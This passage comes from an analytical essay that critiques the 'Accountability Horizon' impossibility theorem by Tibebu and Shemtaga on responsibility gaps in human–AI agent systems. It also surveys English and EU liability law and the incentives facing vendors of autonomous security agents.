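2. To predict the outcome, each member has to predict an agent whose behaviour is partly hidden. Tibebu and Shemtaga conclude that κ<sub>*i*</sub> ≤ 1 − Λ for every member.
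3. By the foreseeability bound, the shares add up to at most *n*(1 − Λ).
4. Completeness requires a total of 1, so *n*(1 − Λ) must be at least 1. This is impossible when

Λ > 1 − 1/*n*.

The right-hand side is the Accountability Horizon. For the analyst and two agents, *n* = 3 and the horizon is about 0.667. If both agents have an executive autonomy of 0.9 and an epistemic autonomy of 0.8, then Λ = 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, which is above the horizon. Each member can bear at most 0.28, so the three can bear 0.84 in total, leaving 0.16 of the responsibility with nobody. Small changes to the system have a large effect on this figure.

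| System | Most that each member can bear | Most that all can bear | Unassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| One analyst and two agents | 0.28 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| The same, with epistemic autonomy reduced to 0.7 | 0.37 | 1.11 | 0 |
| A second analyst added to the cycle | 0.28 | 1.12 | 0 |
| One analyst and one agent | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.44 |

Tibebu and Shemtaga say that transparency and audits cannot solve the problem unless they reduce autonomy. But in their model, making an agent's beliefs easier to predict counts as reducing its autonomy, as in the table's second row. An owner would call this better transparency, since the agent still acts without asking anyone.

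The third row is harder to accept because adding a second analyst removes the deficit, even though that analyst understands the agents no better than the first. In practice, extra reviewers often make it less clear who should have stopped a mistake. The non-vacuity axiom prevents an allocation from spreading responsibility too thinly, but it has no effect here unless the minimum share is above 0.28.

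Some of the responsibility is also assigned to the agents themselves. In the three-member cycle, the two agents can bear up to 0.56 between them and the analyst only 0.28, which leaves 0.16 unassigned. Software cannot pay compensation or feel blame, so from a victim's point of view the agents' share is unassigned too, for a total of 0.72.

### What 3,000 simulated systems can show

Tibebu and Shemtaga tested the theorem on 3,000 randomly generated systems of five people and five agents, with 1,000 systems at each of three densities of connection. The unassigned share was zero in every system below the horizon and positive in every system above it that contained a cycle of people and agents. Where it was positive, it averaged 0.11 at the lowest density and 0.28 at the highest, because densely connected networks have shorter cycles.

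These results were certain in advance because the program calculated the unassigned share as 1 − *n*(1 − Λ), which is positive exactly when Λ exceeds 1 − 1/*n*. The test can find a programming error but not a false axiom or a gap in the proof. Tibebu and Shemtaga acknowledge that it checks only internal consistency, not whether the model fits real systems. A more informative experiment would have people and agents work together on a task, ask each to predict the outcome, and compare their predictions with the proposed limit.

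### Rare accidents and hidden coins

The foreseeability bound treats the probability of an outcome as a measure of how well someone foresaw it. Suppose two technicians, working without AI, look after a pressure valve that they know from long experience has a 1 in 1,000 chance of bursting in any year. They understand the risk perfectly, but each can bear at most 0.001 of the responsibility if the valve bursts. At least 0.998 is then unassigned, a far larger deficit than in the case with two highly autonomous agents.

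Tibebu and Shemtaga do not address this problem. They describe the bound as absolute, even when everyone's foresight is low, and say that a legitimate allocation always exists below the horizon and in systems without feedback cycles. Their proof that one exists requires the members' probabilities to add up to at least 1, which they justify by citing a legal test of causation. But a test of who caused an accident cannot make the accident more probable. The technicians' probabilities add up to 0.002, so the axioms fail for them at any level of autonomy.

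This matters for defensive agents because most of their serious mistakes should be rare. If an agent wrongly revokes every credential once in 10,000 incidents, and everyone involved knows that figure, no group of realistic size could bear full responsibility under the axioms. A sensible rule would base responsibility on whether a person knew, or should have known, that the risk was too high to take. A driver who speeds past a school and hits a child is fully responsible, even though the chance of hitting one on that trip was tiny.

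The proof also fails for common outcomes. Its second step shows that hidden information limits how much a member can learn about what an agent will do, but wrongly takes this as a limit on the probability the member can assign to the outcome. At full autonomy that limit is zero, yet someone who cannot see how a coin has landed still gives heads a probability of one half. If the response agent isolates the server in 90% of similar incidents, the analyst can look up that figure and assign isolation a probability of about 0.9, well over the supposed maximum of 0.28. Without the second step, the proof does not establish the horizon.

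A defender could redefine foresight as the quality of a forecast instead of the probability it gives. The technicians would then have excellent foresight, which seems right. But the limit of 1 − Λ would need a new proof, and it isn't clear that shares of responsibility should add up to 1 on that scale.

### Whether real agents fit the model

The first step of the proof excludes everyone outside the cycle, which in the security centre means the manager who chose the agents and the vendor that trained their model. Both affected the outcome by shaping how the agents react. They are left out because the proof's model begins after their decisions, although a court would probably consider them first.

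Tibebu and Shemtaga also assume that an agent's behaviour is a mixture of two policies:

(1 − α) × human-aligned policy + α × autonomous policy,

where α is the executive autonomy. They say that an agent built on a language model fits this pattern because it follows instructions but chooses its own tools. In practice these are seldom separate. An agent that checks the maintenance calendar before isolating a server is choosing a tool in order to follow its instructions.

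The agent's behaviour doesn't determine α either. Suppose people would isolate a server in 50% of one kind of incident, and the agent does so in 70%. This fits α = 0.4 with an autonomous policy that always isolates, since 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.7. It also fits α = 0.9 with an autonomous policy that isolates about 72% of the time. If epistemic autonomy is 0.8, the compound autonomy is 0.32 in the first case and 0.72 in the second. These values are on opposite sides of the horizon for three members.

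For agents that do not divide neatly into two policies, Tibebu and Shemtaga measure autonomy by how much a person's information reveals about the agent's action beyond what the agent's own state reveals. A fixed playbook's state completely determines its action, so a person's information adds nothing. The playbook therefore gets the maximum autonomy score, even though anyone can read it and know what it will do.

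Even with an agreed definition, the scores would need to be precise. Tibebu and Shemtaga calculate that an error of δ in each score can change the compound autonomy by up to 2δ. The system in the example is only 0.053 above the horizon, so each score would have to be accurate to within about 0.027. They suggest estimating the scores from approval records and from how far people's predictions differ from the agent's, but have not yet done so for a working system.

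### Blame need not add up to one

The completeness axiom treats responsibility as a fixed quantity to divide among those involved. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman rejected this view in 1985, arguing that one person's responsibility does not shrink because others are responsible too. Suppose two administrators separately order the same reckless mass revocation, and either order would have been enough. Each seems as much to blame as if the other had given no order, and if each is fully responsible, the total is 2.

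Compensation differs from blame because the payments normally have to add up to the victim's loss. Completeness is therefore a reasonable rule for sharing out costs, while a limit based on foresight is reasonable for blame. The theorem applies both rules to the same shares, so much of the apparent impossibility disappears if an organisation decides separately whom to blame and who pays.

Several existing legal rules hold people liable without limiting what they owe to the probability they would have assigned to the accident. Under strict liability, a company pays for certain harms even if it took every reasonable care. Under vicarious liability, a blameless employer pays for an employee's negligence at work. Under joint and several liability, a victim can recover the whole loss from any one of several wrongdoers, who must then divide it among themselves. If two companies are liable for a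 loss of €100,000 and one is bankrupt, the other pays all of it. Tibebu and Shemtaga cite joint and several liability in support of completeness, although it conflicts with their foreseeability bound.

They could answer that these rules divide money, while their theorem concerns legitimate accountability, which requires more. The distinction is fair, but it makes the result much narrower. Their conclusion also allows the law's solution. They say an organisation can keep highly autonomous agents if it gives up either full allocation or the two axioms that tie each member's share to their causal effect and foresight. Strict product liability still requires causation, so it gives up only the limit based on foresight.

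Tibebu and Shemtaga also acknowledge that their model assumes a fixed network of connections and feedback that settles into a single stable state, which a team of agents under attack may never reach. They add that their impossibility result no longer holds in ethical traditions that treat responsibility as collective, such as Ubuntu.

They propose assigning responsibility to coalitions as well as individuals. If an analyst's change and an agent's reaction were harmless separately but caused a lockout together, the pair would be responsible for the part that neither caused alone. They suggest dividing responsibility using cooperative game theory, including the Shapley value, which averages how much each member adds over every order in which the members could join. In this example, the analyst and the agent would each get half. They leave the details to a later paper, where they will have to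 explain what it means to hold a coalition responsible when it includes software. Joint and several liability already gives victims a practical answer by letting them pursue whichever member has the money.

### Who owes what under current law

The fullest recent account of English law on the subject is the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, which a panel of lawyers and academics published in July 2026. It does not bind the courts, but they have decided few cases about AI harms so far. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) summarises the panel's view that existing law is generally adequate for such cases. An AI system is not a legal person, so liability must fall on the people and companies that build, supply and use it. Contracts will usually determine liability among those companies, and the law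 of negligence covers most other cases.

For a defensive agent, the duties might look like this.

| Party | Main duties | Possible failure in the mass lockout |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer, the organisation that uses the agent | Reasonable care in limiting and supervising it | Did not tell the agent about the maintenance or cap the accounts it could disable |
| Vendor of the agent | What the contract promises, and reasonable care in design and testing | Did not test the agent with drifting clocks |
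| Service provider that runs the agent for clients | What the contract promises, and professional skill and care | Let the agent act before calling a person |

A deployer cannot always avoid liability by outsourcing the work. Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) discusses duties that an organisation cannot delegate, using the example of an NHS trust that uses a supplier's AI tool. Pinsent Masons' *Liabilities arising from use of AI explored by UK experts* explains that an employer may also be vicariously liable when an employee uses AI carelessly. But Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) notes that nobody is vicariously liable for the acts of the AI itself. If an agent locks out staff after an employee gave it a careless instruction, the employer may have to pay damages, but a claim in negligence fails if no person was careless.

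A vendor that keeps updating its agent may take on more responsibility. According to A&O Shearman, the panel thought that software updates could support a duty of care. A company that makes a general-purpose language model is less exposed, because it is usually not liable for unforeseeable or badly tested uses of its model. Professionals who provide services can be negligent in how they use AI, but also for failing to use it where a competent colleague would have.

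English law uses foreseeability differently from the theorem. The panel thought it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for an AI's autonomous acts, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". Foreseeability is therefore a condition of liability, not a cap on its amount, and it concerns the kind of act rather than the exact sequence of events. An owner need not have foreseen the drifting clocks if it was foreseeable that the agent might wrongly lock people out.

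In the theorem, each person's share of responsibility falls as agents become more autonomous, but autonomy can also have the opposite effect. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports that under English law, a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system can do without human input. *SecODD*'s accountability score similarly rises when people had little chance to intervene.

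*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article in the Journal of Tort Law, proposes that US judges should more readily find that a developer owed a duty of care when an agent injures someone. It argues that developers choose to make systems opaque when they put accuracy and efficiency ahead of predictability, so they should not benefit from that opacity in court. Judges would still examine the facts when deciding whether the developer breached the duty and whether the harm was too remote. This would make it easier to bring a claim without making developers liable for everything their agents do.

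Victims can still go uncompensated even when someone was careless, because an opaque agent or poor records may make it impossible to prove what would have happened without the carelessness. If nobody was at fault and no strict liability applies, the panel says that "the risk of harm lies where it falls", meaning on the victim. Negligence law leaves this part of the responsibility gap open, and English product liability currently covers little of it because it applies mainly to AI built into physical products. In October 2026 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, proposed treating software and AI as products. Its final report is expected in late 2027, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026).

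### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) already counts software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, a date the EU corrected from 9 December in May 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, although a substantial modification may bring one under the new rules, according to Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*.

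A product is defective if it is not as safe as people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider the effect of any ability to learn after sale. If the product is meant to prevent damage, they must also consider whether it failed to do so. A defensive agent might therefore be defective because it missed an intruder or because it isolated the wrong server.

Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the sale. That defence is not available if the cause was software, an update or the lack of a necessary safety update within the manufacturer's control. According to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a product stays within that control for as long as the manufacturer can update it. A vendor could not use this defence for a fault it introduced with a new model months after the sale.

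The owner can also become a manufacturer. The directive's definition includes anyone who develops a product for their own use, which would cover a security centre that builds its own agent. The definition can also include someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it into service.

Suppose a vendor's defective agent wrongly disconnects a hospital server, and a patient is injured as a result. The patient can claim the full loss from the vendor, even if a careless hospital technician or an intruder contributed to the injury. No contract can take that right away. The patient must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but a court will presume the defect if the vendor fails to disclose relevant evidence as the directive requires. The vendor can try to rebut the presumption, so it has another reason to keep good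 records.

The hospital cannot use the directive to recover its own losses from the outage, because only natural persons can claim. They can claim for death, injury, damage to property they do not use exclusively for work, and loss of data they do not use for work. Customers whose only harm is being unable to log in for a day have no claim under it. Most of the harm from a mass lockout would therefore be left to contracts and national law. The Commission had proposed separate EU rules on fault-based AI liability but withdrew them in the second half of 2025, according to Micallef Grimaud (2026) in *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*.

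Liability here still depends partly on foreseeability. A manufacturer avoids liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. Member states may remove this defence under certain conditions. Because the test is what anyone could have known, a manufacturer cannot establish the defence by showing only that it was unaware of the defect or that the accident was improbable.

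The directive takes effect through national laws, which are due by 9 December 2026. By June only Hungary had adopted one, and on 4 December Ireland had not published a draft.

### Why deciding who pays does not give control

Liability encourages companies to control their agents, but only while control costs less than the claims it prevents. Suppose a vendor expects its agent to cause two wrongful lockouts a year, each leading to claims of €40,000. A better monitor would prevent them but cost €200,000 a year. A vendor that cares only about money will pay the €80,000 in claims rather than buy the monitor. If the lockouts also cost its customers €500,000 that they cannot recover, the monitor would prevent more losses than it costs, but the vendor would still have no financial reason to buy it.

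A company's ability to pay also limits the threat of liability. A small vendor with €1 million in assets and no insurance has the same amount to lose whether its agent causes €1 million or €20 million of harm. Compulsory insurance would help victims, and an insurer might insist on tests or narrower limits on the agent's authority before offering cover. These conditions would make the agent easier to control only if somebody enforced them.

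A company may be unable to stop a fast agent even if it has every incentive to be careful. Accepting liability for an agent on a vehicle does not restore the vehicle's radio link after an enemy has jammed it. A court may hold a vendor liable for a lockout long after the agent has acted, and in the meantime the agent can repeat the mistake unless someone changes its permissions or gives it the information it lacked.

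*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes separate concepts for responsibility gaps that concern knowledge and for misalignments of control. The distinction is useful because the person who takes the blame may not be the one who could have prevented the harm. Some philosophers suggest that a person could volunteer in advance to accept blame for a machine's acts. An analyst who volunteered but could not change the agent's settings would give victims someone to blame without making the agent safer. An organisation that names one person to answer for its agent should also give that person the power to narrow what the agent is allowed to do, refuse an update and shut it down.
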